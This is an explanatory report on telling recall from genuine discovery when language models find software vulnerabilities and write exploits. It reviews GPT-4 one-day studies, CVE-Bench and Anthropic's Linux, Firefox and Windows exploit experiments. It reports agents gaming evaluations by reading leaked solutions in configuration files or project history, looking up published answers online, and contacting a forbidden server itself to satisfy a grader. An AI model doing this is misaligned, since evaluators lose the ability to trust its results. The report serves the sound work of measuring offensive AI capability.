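# Recall versus genuine discovery in software vulnerabilities and exploits found by language models

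## What counts as a known flaw, a new flaw and a recalled one

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in a program that lets someone do what the program should prevent, such as reading another user's files or taking over the machine. People have searched for flaws for decades, by hand and with automatic tools, and more recently with large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to produce text and code by training on very large collections of both, including a great deal of published writing about security. So when a model reports a flaw or writes an exploit (a program that uses a flaw to do something forbidden), it may have worked out the answer from the code, or it may have reproduced something a person had already written down.

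Recall means producing a flaw or an exploit from a stored or supplied record of it. Discovery means analysing a program's code and finding a flaw that no earlier record identifies in that program. Rediscovery is a looser term that covers any flaw someone else had already found, whether the later finder remembered it or found it independently.

### One flaw, from the faulty line to the exploit

Larder is an invented open-source program that stores files for other machines on a network. Each request contains a file name, preceded by the name's length in bytes. Larder reserves 256 bytes of memory for the name. In 2015 a programmer writes a line that copies the number of bytes given in the request, without checking that this number is 256 or less. A longer name overwrites the memory just after the reserved space. This is a buffer overflow, a very old type of flaw.

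The line is public from the day the programmer uploads it. A model trained on public code may well have taken it in, but nothing in that text marks the line as wrong. (Having seen the code is not the same as having seen the answer, and people do confuse the two.)

In March 2026 a researcher notices the missing check and tells Larder's maintainers privately. According to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such reports, the maintainers then normally validate the report, prepare a remedy and tell the public, and users install the remedy. Everyone involved usually keeps quiet until the public announcement, a period called an embargo. During this time, someone may reserve an identifier in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Larder's example identifier is CVE-1900-1234, because the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*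 (2026) set aside the prefix "CVE-1900-" for examples. A reserved entry has no published details, according to *Vulnerability Status*, a guide to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), so text collected in March could contain at most the identifier.

The April patch is the first substantial clue to the flaw. A patch is the code change that fixes a flaw, and anyone who compares Larder's code before and after it can see where the maintainers added the check. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes the patch as a roadmap to the bug. Maintainers often add a regression test, a small input used to check that the error does not come back, and this test can come close to revealing the trigger. In open projects, the patch and test may be visible before users can install the fix. For the Firefox patches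 in the study, the median wait between the public fix and the release was 19 days. A training collection that includes Larder's code from both March and May contains the information needed to find the flaw, even if the note attached to the change doesn't mention security and reads only "tidy up name handling".

The CVE record comes next. Under the CVE Program's rules, it must name at least one affected product, describe the flaw in prose, and give its type or cause as soon as the organisation that assigned the number can determine it. The type usually comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of kinds of error. Larder's entry might read: "Larder before version 4.2 does not check the length of file names, which lets a remote attacker overwrite memory." A reader who has the source code would need little further searching to find the flaw. The record must also link to a public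 reference that appeared earlier or at the same moment, and it may not be the only first disclosure. The date on a CVE record can therefore be later than the date the flaw became public, which matters to anyone who uses those dates to decide what a model could have known.

In May a blogger publishes a proof of concept, an input that triggers a flaw without necessarily giving an attacker control. This one is a request with an overlong name that crashes Larder. In June someone else posts a working exploit that runs an attacker's own code on the server. A model trained on web text from that summer could, in principle, reproduce all of this, including the exploit, which took the most skill.

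Larder's flaw was a zero-day, meaning that the software's maintainers didn't know about it, until the researcher reported it. After disclosure it is an N-day, or one-day, for as long as some machines run the old version. Definitions of a zero-day vary. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of attacks in 2025, counts a flaw as a zero-day only if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was public. Its tally of 90 would therefore exclude Larder's flaw but could include one that maintainers knew about and had not yet patched. Anthropic's definition, a flaw unknown to the maintainers, is the one relevant to discovery.

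### New to the world, new to the model, derived or recalled

Announcements that a model has "found a new vulnerability" tend to merge three questions: whether the flaw was new to the world, whether it was new to the model, and whether the model derived or recalled it. The answers can differ, as Larder shows.

Suppose a model has a knowledge cutoff of January 2026, the date after which its training data is said to contain little or nothing. In July someone gives it Larder's old source code, with no internet connection and no hints, and it reports the missing check. This has been public since April, but the model had no record of it, so it must have found the flaw by reading the code. The report reveals nothing new about Larder, though it is decent evidence of the model's skill.

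If a model whose cutoff is September 2026 is given the same code and produces an identical report, the answer may have been in its training data, a condition that researchers call contamination. Contamination makes recall possible but does not establish that it happened. One terse advisory among trillions of words may leave no usable trace, and the model may have followed the length field through the program just as the other model did.

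Suppose instead that Larder's programmer copied the faulty line from an older program, Pantry, whose maintainers fixed it in 2018 without anyone telling the Larder project. A model that flags the line in February 2026 is the first to report the flaw in Larder, but Pantry's fix has been public for eight years. This is an inherited flaw, one that remains in a program after being fixed in another that shares the same ancestral code. (The best-known real case involves the operating system FreeBSD and a flaw that the maintainers of Kerberos, a login system, fixed in 2007.) A new CVE number does not settle whether the flaw was already known. Products that share the vulnerable code must share one number, but the CVE Program tells assigners to issue separate numbers if they are unsure whether two products share it. An inherited flaw can therefore receive its own number simply because nobody traced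 the code's origin.

A flaw can also be known to only a few people. A model that finds the missing check in late March, during the embargo, is not the first to find it, but it cannot have copied the researcher who was. People also find the same flaw separately. Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days*, a review of 2022, reports frequent "bug collisions", in which separate attackers use the same flaw or a researcher reports one that attackers turn out to have. It can be hard to tell afterwards whether one finder learned of a flaw from another. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, describes a flaw in Apple's macOS that two researchers, Tielei Wang and Xinru Chi, found in December 2020 by looking for relatives of an earlier one. They presented it at a conference in April 2021. Attackers used the same flaw that year, with the same technique, and may have taken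 it from the talk or had it already. The exploit alone is not enough to tell which, and the same is true of an exploit written by a model.

A model can also be right without recalling or deriving a flaw, by flagging code that resembles code that is often faulty. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) tested this by training models on pairs of nearly identical code, one vulnerable and the other patched. The models struggled to learn from the pairs, and the paper concludes that their high scores on another data set probably came from using surface patterns as shortcuts. *VulReaD* (2026) gives an example from R2Vul, an existing detector built on a language model. R2Vul correctly marked a function as vulnerable, but it put the flaw in the CWE category for releasing an invalid pointer, when the real error was a failure to release memory. These results may not apply to the strongest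 current systems, since one of the models in the first paper was deepseek-llm-7b-chat, which is small and old by now. Even so, a verdict of "vulnerable" alone is weak evidence that a model or a person has understood the flaw.

### The flaw, its type and the technique

A flaw, its type and the technique that turns it into an exploit can each be new or old. Larder's missing check was new in March 2026, but buffer overflows were already well known, and the June exploit may have used textbook methods.

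This is normal for people as well as models. Stone, who studied zero-days at Google's Project Zero, reviewed the 58 that defenders caught attackers using in 2021. Thirty-nine involved memory corruption, and 17 of those were use-after-free errors, where a program keeps using memory it has already given back. Only two of the 58 stood out to her as novel. One of them, CVE-2021-30860, shows the difference between a flaw, its type and its exploit. The flaw was new, but its type was a classic integer overflow, a calculation whose result is too large for the space that holds it. Two of Stone's colleagues ranked the exploit among the most technically sophisticated they had ever seen. Memory errors made up two thirds of Stone's 58 but only about 35% of the 2025 zero-days that Charrier and colleagues tracked. Charrier and colleagues also describe that year's flaws as known problems that persist, including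 command injection, where an attacker gets a program to run supplied text as a command.

A finding can still count as a discovery if the model had read about thousands of similar flaws. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that most security flaws found each year are variants or instances of known patterns, that entirely new classes are uncommon, and that language models are good at matching patterns at scale. It adds that exploitation strategies are widely available online and in training data. A model that finds a new overflow and attacks it with a standard technique has recalled the type of flaw and the technique, as any competent human researcher would, but not the flaw itself.

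The boundary is unclear for variants, which are new instances of a known flaw pattern in the same program or another. In 2021 attackers used a flaw in Apple's Safari browser that, as Stone notes, closely resembled one that Chromium's developers had fixed in January 2020. The finder of such a flaw surely deserves some credit for analysis, but less than the finder of a flaw that resembles no published one. A strict standard that gave no credit for variants would also exclude many flaws found by people. Stone (2021) reports in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* that a quarter of the zero-days detected that year were closely related to publicly disclosed flaws, and Google counted 17 variants among the 41 detected in 2022. It seems better to record how closely each flaw resembles the nearest published one than to label every flaw "new" or "old".

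### Four routes by which a known answer reaches a model

The most discussed route is through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has retained. *VULPO* (2025), a paper on training models to detect flaws, acknowledges that removing every overlap with the training data is inherently difficult because developers keep updating models while relatively few new CVEs are disclosed. Its check on unseen CVEs used only 31 pairs of vulnerable and patched code.

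The most obvious way for a model to learn of a known flaw is through the prompt. A tester may give it a CVE description, a patch or the name of the faulty function, often with good reason, since real attackers have these too. In their Firefox test, Xiao and colleagues gave the model the public code change with the regression test removed, but withheld the advisory text and the original reporter's trigger. In their Windows test, they chose flaws from after the models' knowledge cutoffs but supplied Microsoft's advisory. Neither set-up hides where the flaw is, but the model must still build the exploit, so a success is evidence that it can write exploits and very little evidence that it can find flaws.

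A model can also get the answer from files in its working environment, where testers may leave it by accident. Most recent tests run the model as an agent, which works in a loop with tools such as a command line. The software around it, called a harness, supplies its instructions, tools and limits. The agent can read any file left within its reach. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that agents had discovered a solution to one of its hacking exercises in a configuration file exposed by mistake. Project history is an even richer source. A copy of Larder from March may include a log of later changes, including April's patch, unless someone removes it. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, reports that users of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair old bugs in real projects, caught agents looking up the future state of the code this way.

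Models can also look up answers on the web. In logs that CAISI reviewed in 2025 from a set of 40 hacking exercises, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved exercises by finding published solutions in three instances, and the older o3 did so once. In two of 498 SWE-bench tasks, o3 fetched a newer version of the software and read how its developers had fixed the bug. CAISI warns that its search of the logs may have missed some cases.

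CAISI keeps answers that arrive during a test apart from answers in the training data, and the reason is practical. A flaw published after a model's release cannot be in its weights, but an agent with a browser can look it up in seconds. A late date closes one route only. (How to check each of them for a given claim is a subject of its own.)

### Why the difference matters

Recall and discovery support different predictions. Suppose a hospital still runs the 2025 version of Larder, and a bank runs a file server that it wrote itself and whose code it has never shared. A model that can reproduce CVE-1900-1234 and its exploit is a danger to the hospital. That ability is almost no evidence of what the model could do to the bank's server, for which no advisory, patch or exploit exists. Estimating that, or how much the model could help the bank's engineers if they used it first, requires cases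 in which it found flaws in code that nobody had examined, or at least cases in which no record of the flaw could have reached the model.

Recalled flaws can still cause harm. Xiao and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days, because attackers target the many systems that are still unpatched. WannaCry, the malware that spread across Windows machines worldwide in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. Charrier and colleagues observe that the time between an N-day's disclosure and its widespread exploitation is shrinking. Medical devices and industrial control systems often wait for fixed maintenance windows or depend on a vendor for any update at all. While they remain unpatched, an exploit that a model recalls works as well against them as one it invented.

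## GPT-4 and fifteen published vulnerabilities

In April 2024, four researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could attack real software without human help if someone first told it what was wrong with the software. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT-4 agent the published descriptions of 15 known flaws, and it exploited 13. Without the descriptions, it exploited one. The group made the same comparison in two later studies, and other researchers were still running the second in 2026.

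### The flaws and the agent

Fourteen of the flaws came from the CVE list. The fifteenth, ACIDRain, came from a 2017 academic paper. In this attack, someone sends requests to a site such as an online shop at nearly the same moment so that the database mishandles them. Attackers once used a form of it to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. Most of the other flaws were in websites and web tools, including three in WordPress plugins and one in alf.io, a ticket-reservation system. Outside the web, one was in runc, which runs software in isolated packages called containers, and one was in Astropy, a Python package for astronomers. Five of the 15 involved cross-site scripting, an old and common type of error that lets an attacker plant a script in a page other people visit. Eight were rated "high" or "critical" in severity.

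Fang and colleagues had to rebuild each vulnerable system in a sandbox, so they used only open-source software. They also dropped flaws they could not reproduce, and cite overly vague CVE descriptions as one reason for those failures. This selection favours well-documented flaws, so the results apply to flaws with a usable public record and would probably be worse for CVEs picked at random.

The agent was a simple 91-line program that gave GPT-4 a web browser, a terminal, a code interpreter, a file editor and a web search tool. A separate prompt encouraged the model to be creative and not give up.

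The agent could also retrieve each flaw's CVE description, which is usually short. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) quotes one for the WordPress plugin Tutor LMS. It gives the affected versions, the cause (a missing permission check on several functions) and the consequence (strangers can add, change or delete data), but not which page an attacker would need to visit or what to send there.

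### The results as counts

Fang and colleagues gave the agent five attempts at each flaw and counted the flaw as exploited if any attempt worked. By that measure, GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 (86.7%). Its success rate over single attempts was 40%. It failed on Iris, a web platform for investigating security incidents, whose menus the agent couldn't navigate, and on Hertzbeat, whose detailed description was in Chinese.

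Nine other models, GPT-3.5 and eight openly available ones, scored zero. The largest of the open models was a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The vulnerability scanners ZAP and Metasploit also scored zero, but that comparison is weak because Fang and colleagues could not run the scanners on several of the flaws, and they note that the scanners cannot exploit flaws autonomously.

Without the description, GPT-4's score fell to 7%, or one flaw in 15. Fang and colleagues found that it had identified the right flaw in five cases (33.3%) but exploited only one of those five.

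Eleven of the 15 flaws had publication dates after 6 November 2023, the date that Fang and colleagues give as GPT-4's knowledge cutoff. With the descriptions, the agent exploited nine of these (82%) and all four of the older ones. It would be easy to read the gap between 82% and 100% as a sign that the model remembered the older flaws, but the numbers are far too small for that. If two failures fall at random among 15 flaws, both land among the 11 later ones 52% of the time. Given a perfect score on the older four, the agent would have had to fail on eight of the 11 later flaws before chance became an unlikely explanation by the usual one-in-twenty standard. For the same reason, the data cannot rule out a large benefit from memory. (Later studies make this comparison on larger sets.)

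The nine successes are more informative than the comparison. If the dates are right, GPT-4 can't have learned those nine exploits in training. The evidence is weaker for one of them, the Astropy exploit. Its vulnerability record dates from March 2024, but the record's number begins with CVE-2023, so someone had probably reported the flaw the year before, and a fix may have been public by the cutoff.

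Fang and colleagues also report that GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the flaws past the cutoff. No whole number out of 11 gives that percentage, but five out of nine does, so they may have counted only the nine later flaws that the agent had exploited with the description. In that case, all five flaws it identified postdated its training, and it identified none of the four it might have remembered. If it were relying on recall, we would expect it to do better on those four, though with so few flaws the result could easily be luck.

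### What withholding the description tests

Without the description, which names the flaw, an agent must find the flaw before working out how to exploit it. Fang and colleagues conclude from the drop in success that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them, and that finding them is the harder task.

Finding the flaw was probably not the only extra difficulty when the agent had no description. It identified five flaws but exploited only one. At its 87% success rate on flaws it was told about, it should have exploited about four. The description may have supplied useful detail beyond the flaw's identity, or identifying the flaw may have required less precision than exploiting it. The agent may also have hit a limit on how much it could do. It took 24.3 actions on average with the description and 21.3 without, even though the task was much bigger without it. Fang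 and colleagues observed that it tended to settle on one type of attack and never go back to try another.

Comparing scores with and without the description does not help distinguish memory from reasoning, because both would produce the same drop when the description is removed. A model that has memorised the exploit posted in June for Larder, the invented file server from the previous section, may reproduce it when told that Larder does not check the length of file names, because the description acts as a cue. Given only a running copy of Larder, the model may never produce it. A second model that has memorised nothing would also do better with the description, since it could go straight to the file name instead of testing everything Larder does.

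A low score without the description doesn't show that the model has no memory of the flaw, and a high score wouldn't show that the model discovered it independently. The agent can still see what software it is attacking, and the product name and version may be enough for it to recall a published flaw or find one through a web search.

### Rohlf's objections

Ten days after the paper appeared, the security specialist Chris Rohlf published a rebuttal, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024). He argues that GPT-4 was probably retrieving existing exploits and fitting them together. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, though not necessarily the same 11 that postdate the cutoff. Most of the exploits were only a few lines long, and the NVD entry for each flaw linked to them.

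The paper supports his account of how the agent could have found the exploits. Fang and colleagues list web search among the agent's tools, but they report no restriction on what it could look up and don't say how often it searched. A successful run could therefore have consisted of reading the description, searching for the flaw and adapting what came up. The late publication dates don't rule this out.

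Still, published exploits of the kind Rohlf found can't account for every success. The agent exploited 13 flaws and he found exploits for 11, which leaves at least two for which he reports none. One of these is ACIDRain, which has no CVE number and therefore no NVD entry, although the 2017 paper describes the attack. A published exploit evidently wasn't always enough either, because the agent failed on Hertzbeat even though, according to Rohlf, the advisory contained a proof of concept that was easy to extract.

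Rohlf proposed a cleaner test, in which GPT-4 would get the CVE description and no internet access. He tried this and GPT-4 failed, because the description left out a technical detail that the public exploits supplied. (He mentions the Astropy flaw just before this, but the missing detail fits the runc flaw.) This is some evidence that the description alone didn't give GPT-4 enough information to exploit that flaw. But he reports no series of attempts, and the agent in the study failed on 60% of its individual attempts, so a single failure is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 could succeed in five attempts.

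He also correctly points out that Fang and colleagues never state whether the agent could read the vulnerable program's source code. They mention only that they reproduced the flaws in a sandbox. This matters because working out an exploit from code is a different task from probing a website from outside. They also released no agent code or outputs, and they withheld the prompts at OpenAI's request but offered them to people who asked. Logs of the 13 successes would have shown whether the agent had opened a page with the exploit on it, which is the fact most in dispute.

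Rohlf claims more in his title than his evidence supports. He shows that GPT-4 could have copied an exploit for most of the flaws, but not that it did so in any particular run. His wider view, that there was little evidence of models exploiting complex flaws, was fair in April 2024 but is now out of date, because Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had built working exploits from Firefox patches. That result doesn't strengthen the earlier GPT-4 study, whose conclusions depend on its own runs.

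### "Zero-day" as a missing description

Fang and colleagues do not seem to have answered Rohlf directly. The nearest thing to a reply is in the group's next paper. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) says the researchers "manually ensured that the agents did not search for the vulnerabilities", but doesn't explain how.

All 14 flaws in the study had CVE numbers, with publication dates between February and May 2024, although the title suggests that the agents found flaws nobody knew about. The paper defines a zero-day as a flaw unknown to whoever runs the system, and in the experiments the word means that the agents didn't receive the flaw's description. By the definition used in this report, these flaws are N-days.

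Zhu and colleagues were trying to fix the weakness that the first study had exposed, the agent's habit of sticking with one idea. They divided the work. A planning agent explored the website, a manager chose among six specialists, most of them devoted to one type of web attack, and the specialists could try again with better instructions. With GPT-4 this team exploited 42% of the flaws in five attempts, or about six of 14. A single GPT-4 agent without the description did half as well, which makes about three, and one with the description exploited about 11. (Readers may come across higher figures. Tech Newsday's *GPT-4 Autonomously Hacks Zero-Day Security Flaws with 53% Success Rate* gave the team eight flaws out of 15, but the current version of the paper has 14 flaws and the lower score.)

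These six are better evidence of reasoning than the 13 in the earlier study. All the flaws postdated the model's training, and the agents had no description and, if the researchers' precaution worked, no help from search. Answers may still have leaked through the five or six documents given to each specialist, which the researchers had collected from the web "for the specific vulnerability at hand". Since each specialist handled a type of attack, these were probably general guides to that type, but the wording could also mean write-ups of the actual flaws. Removing the documents roughly halved the success rate on single attempts.

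The flaw in alf.io appears in both studies and shows how much a description can help. In the first study, the single agent had the description and exploited the flaw. In the second, the team had no description and failed because the flaw was at an address that the website never mentioned. According to Rohlf, exploiting it appears to take only a request to that address. Nearly all the difficulty was in finding the address, which the published record already gave.

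An agent working without a description can also exploit a different flaw from the one listed in the CVE. In one run against flusity-CMS, a program for managing websites, a specialist agent exploited a different cross-site scripting flaw and found the listed one only on a later try.

### CVE-Bench and its later versions

In 2025 the group turned this comparison into a benchmark, CVE-Bench, which contains 40 critical-rated flaws in open-source web applications, all published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. The agent receives the NVD description in the one-day setting but not in the zero-day setting. An automatic grader checks whether the agent has achieved any of eight results, such as reading a secret table in the database or logging in as the administrator.

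Zhu and colleagues tested three agent systems, all running GPT-4o, with five attempts per flaw. In their results section, the best scores are 13% without the description and 25% with it, or about five and ten flaws. Their introduction instead gives 13% as the best score with the description, and the abstract gives 13% but names no setting, so anyone quoting that figure should check which setting it refers to.

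One of the three systems, AutoGPT, did better without the description than with it. Zhu and colleagues found from its logs that it had sometimes exploited easier flaws than the ones in the CVE entries. In a payroll program, for example, it broke in through the login form, while the listed flaw was on another page. The grader accepts any route, which is realistic because attackers can use any flaw that works. But this means that a success in the zero-day setting isn't necessarily a rediscovery of the listed flaw, and a description may even lead an agent away from an easier one.

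Some of the early successes weren't break-ins. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, a later post by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes an agent that kept passing one of the harder tasks, which was to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The agent had contacted the server itself. The grader also gave credit for some database attacks that never ran. Correcting this second error, which affected nine tasks, lowered agents' success rates by up to 32.5%. The 2025 scores date from before these repairs and are probably too high. The update also stopped storing fixed secrets in the benchmark's files, in case a future model trained on them.

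The most recent results are from *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which ran version 2.1 with DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B. The paper compared a fixed agent, run 16 times on each target, with one that studied its failed attempts and rewrote its own instructions and tools, also limited to 16 attempts. Kimi-K2.5 did best in both settings, and the table shows its results beside the earlier ones, with percentages converted to numbers of flaws.

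| Study | System | Attempts per flaw | Flaws | Exploited with description | Exploited without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4, single agent | 5 | 15 | 13 | 1 |
| Zhu and colleagues, teams study | GPT-4, single agent | 5 | 14 | about 11 | about 3 |
| Zhu and colleagues, teams study | GPT-4, team | 5 | 14 | not tested | about 6 |
| Zhu and colleagues, CVE-Bench | GPT-4o, best score in each setting | 5 | 40 | 10 | 5 |
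| Fan and colleagues | Kimi-K2.5, fixed agent | 16 | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Fan and colleagues | Kimi-K2.5, self-revising agent | 16 | 40 | 18 | 15 |

The rows differ in their flaws, grading and number of attempts, so they don't show a trend. The comparison within Fan and colleagues' work is fair, however, and the self-revising agent gained more there without the description than with it. For Qwen3-235B the gap closed, at 13 flaws in each setting. None of the four models was among the strongest of 2026, so the best systems could score higher.

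These results don't establish that agents have become nearly as good at finding flaws as at using them, because the models may have learned about these flaws in training. The flaws became public in the spring of 2024, and all four models came out more than a year later, so their training data may include the advisories and the exploits. Better searching may also be part of the explanation, and so may easier flaws that nobody listed. Steel.dev, a site that tracks tests of AI agents, notes that the benchmark's own reference exploits remain private to prevent contamination. However, Zhu and colleagues drew on published proofs of concept wherever they existed, and models may have seen those. Leaving out the description in the teams study withheld information that GPT-4 had never seen in training, but a model from 2026 may already have learned it. OpenAI faced the same problem with a different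 exploit benchmark in September 2026, when its Astra model scored 100%, and responded by building a new test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August.

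## Exploits written from published patches

A patch shows where the flaw is, but a model may still reproduce an exploit that somebody has already posted instead of writing its own. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected partners, had written more than 20 exploits for published flaws in Linux. The company added in a footnote that the model had sometimes referred to published instructions.

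### The Linux experiment

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory-corruption flaws that people had reported in 2024 and 2025 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They asked which ones looked exploitable, and the model picked 40. They then asked it to write a privilege-escalation exploit for each, which would give an ordinary user root access, meaning full control of the machine. The model could use other flaws if one was not enough. More than half of the attempts succeeded, so at least 21, though the post gives no exact count.

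The footnote concerns "a set of Linux kernel vulnerabilities", probably the same ones, and reports that the model referred to published exploitation walkthroughs in a few cases. It names one of the flaws, CVE-2024-1086. Carlini and colleagues ran their zero-day searches in a container with no internet connection. If the Linux runs used it too, the walkthroughs came from the model's weights. The model may have used walkthroughs in more cases, because the footnote covers only those in which it mentioned one.

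Carlini and colleagues accept that the model might have used prior knowledge in the exploits they describe, but they don't believe it did, because it has written equally sophisticated exploits for previously unreported flaws, where there was nothing to recall. This is reasonable evidence that the model can write such exploits without recall, but weaker evidence that it did so in these runs. A model that can solve a problem may still recall the answer, and CVE-2024-1086 suggests that this model sometimes does.

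Outsiders also couldn't check the comparison in April. Most of the zero-day exploits attacked flaws that were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues published only cryptographic fingerprints of the files. They can use these to prove later that they had the files at the time, but the fingerprints don't reveal the files' contents. They explained only one zero-day exploit in full, for FreeBSD, and described it as relatively straightforward.

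Two of the Linux exploits were chosen for detailed explanation because they best show the model's abilities. In both cases the model started from a CVE identifier and the label of the code change that fixed the flaw, and it had no help after the first prompt. An automatic testing tool had found the first flaw and classed it as an error in reading memory. The flaw also let a user change single bits of memory, and the model used this to build an exploit in half a day for less than $1,000. The second flaw let a user read one byte of memory that the kernel had already freed. Reading memory isn't enough to gain root access, so the model combined this flaw with another published one that let it do so.

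Both exploits look like the product of analysis, but the fixes had been public for over a year. Carlini and colleagues don't say whether they looked for earlier exploits of the same flaws, which would have been the most direct test of their belief.

A word-for-word copy of a public exploit would often have failed, because exploits like these depend on how the kernel was built. Carlini and colleagues expect that compiling the kernel with different settings would break theirs. A model that remembers a public exploit therefore usually has to adapt it, which takes skill, but much less than writing one from scratch.

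### Eighteen Firefox patches

The June study by Xiao and colleagues had better controls. They used 18 security patches for SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. Fifteen shipped in Firefox 148 on 24 February 2026 and three in Firefox 149 on 24 March. For each patch, the model received the public code change, the affected component's name, Mozilla's severity rating and two working copies of the engine, one from the release before the fix and one from the release with it. The model also had a command line and a text editor.

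Xiao and colleagues withheld the regression test, the advisory, the original trigger and the rest of Mozilla's restricted bug report. The model had no internet access, so Rohlf's objection about web searches in the 2024 GPT-4 study doesn't apply.

The models first had to produce a proof of concept, which in this case meant crashing the engine. Each of six models had three attempts per flaw. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on two flaws, the newer Opus 4.8 on 11 and Mythos Preview on 14. Mythos Preview's first crash took about 12 minutes, and 13 of its 14 took no more than 40 minutes. When Xiao and colleagues later ran 50 attempts on every flaw, Mythos Preview crashed the engine every time on seven flaws, and Opus 4.8 did so on one.

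The next task was to turn a crash into a working exploit. Mythos Preview did this for eight flaws, in roughly 12 hours altogether. Opus 4.8 did it for two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for one each, and the other models for none. (The target was the engine running on its own. An attacker would also have to get past the rest of the browser's defences.)

### Running the exploit on the patched version

An exploit counted as a success only if it read a random secret from a file that JavaScript should never be able to reach, and did so on the vulnerable build but not on the patched one. Because the secret was random, a model couldn't pass by printing a remembered answer. Running the exploit on the patched build checked that it used the right flaw.

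Suppose someone claims to have exploited the missing length check in Larder, the invented file server. Version 4.2 fixed that flaw, so the exploit should work on version 4.1 and fail on 4.2. If it still works on 4.2, it must be using another flaw present in both versions.

The comparison is less exact when the two versions differ by more than one fix. Xiao and colleagues compared whole releases, and 15 of their 18 fixes arrived in the same one. If a model submitted an exploit for one of those 15 flaws as an exploit for any of the other 14, it would still work before that release and fail after it. Such mix-ups were probably uncommon, because each model was given a specific patch and the researchers removed duplicate exploits with a language model and by hand, which deals with much of this problem. An exploit can also fail on the patched build for a reason unrelated to the fix, such as relying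 on the exact position of code that has since moved.

None of this helps to detect recall. A published exploit for the right flaw that the model had memorised would pass the test just as a newly invented one would, because both would work on the old version and fail on the new one. To detect recall, we need to know when the relevant information became public and whether the model could have seen it.

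### Were the Firefox fixes in the training data?

Xiao and colleagues used only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days at the time of the test. The models had finished training some time before the test, so a fix could meet this requirement and still be too recent for them to have trained on. The study was published on 8 June, so the newest fix appeared no later than 10 March.

The other end of the range matters more. The study lists neither the date of each fix nor the cutoff of each model, but its figures allow an estimate. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 January 2026 as the latest cutoff among the Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, tested on smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain). The median Firefox fix was public for 19 days before Firefox 148 was released, so at least nine of the 18 fixes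 appeared on or after 5 February. To predate the cutoff, a fix would have had to be public for at least 54 days before the release. A few may have been, but probably not many.

Opus 4.8 came out too late for the smart-contract test, but Xiao and colleagues included it in their Windows experiment. They say that all the flaws in that experiment postdate the cutoff of every model tested. The earliest flaws date from January, so Opus 4.8's cutoff can't be much later than the other models'.

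Some of the flaws might also have been familiar from an earlier model's work. According to Carlini and colleagues, Firefox 148 fixed flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the JavaScript engine, so some of the 15 may be among them. A later model would benefit only if Anthropic had trained it on records of that work, which neither study discusses. This risk seems small compared with the usual one from public write-ups, but dates alone can't rule it out.

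### Twenty-one Windows flaws

The Windows experiment is the best evidence in the study that a model can write an exploit without having seen one. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026, all of which let an ordinary user gain higher privileges. Windows source code isn't public, so the models worked from the compiled programs before and after the patch. They also had a partial reconstruction of the code, a list of the changed functions, Microsoft's public symbols (which give the names and addresses of functions) and its short advisory. Again, they had no network access.

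Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 18 of the 21 flaws, all within six hours and for about $2,200. Opus 4.8 did so through 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 through 13 each. For eight of the flaws, Mythos Preview also wrote a full exploit that took an ordinary user to SYSTEM, the most powerful account on a Windows machine. These eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model produced a full exploit, although Opus 4.8 got as far as reading and writing memory at will.

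Xiao and colleagues graded the Windows exploits differently. They recompiled each submission, ran it on a fresh virtual machine and checked which account it ended up with. A language model then read the record of the run and confirmed that the exploit used the assigned flaw. They don't mention running the Windows exploits on the patched version, so the evidence that each exploit used its assigned flaw depends more on that model's judgement than it does for Firefox.

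If the dates are right, no advisory, patch or exploit for these flaws was in the training data, and the models couldn't fetch one without network access. The advisory they received gives the type of flaw and its severity, which is far less information than an exploit contains. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and wrote a complete exploit for one rated "unlikely". Flaws with such ratings probably attract fewer public exploits.

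So Mythos Preview almost certainly worked out those eight exploits itself, though it may have built them from methods people had used against Windows for years. Xiao and colleagues don't describe the exploits in enough detail to tell whether it did.

Working security researchers report similar speed, but with far less control over what the model knew. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, downloaded the source changes from security patches for React, a widely used tool for building websites. With a language model's help, he had a working exploit in 30 minutes, which used to take experienced people days. This is useful evidence of how quickly attackers can now move after a patch, but it is very weak evidence about recall because an expert was guiding the model, there was only one case, and the account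 doesn't say whether anyone had already published an exploit.

### ExploitGym and the 69 unintended successes

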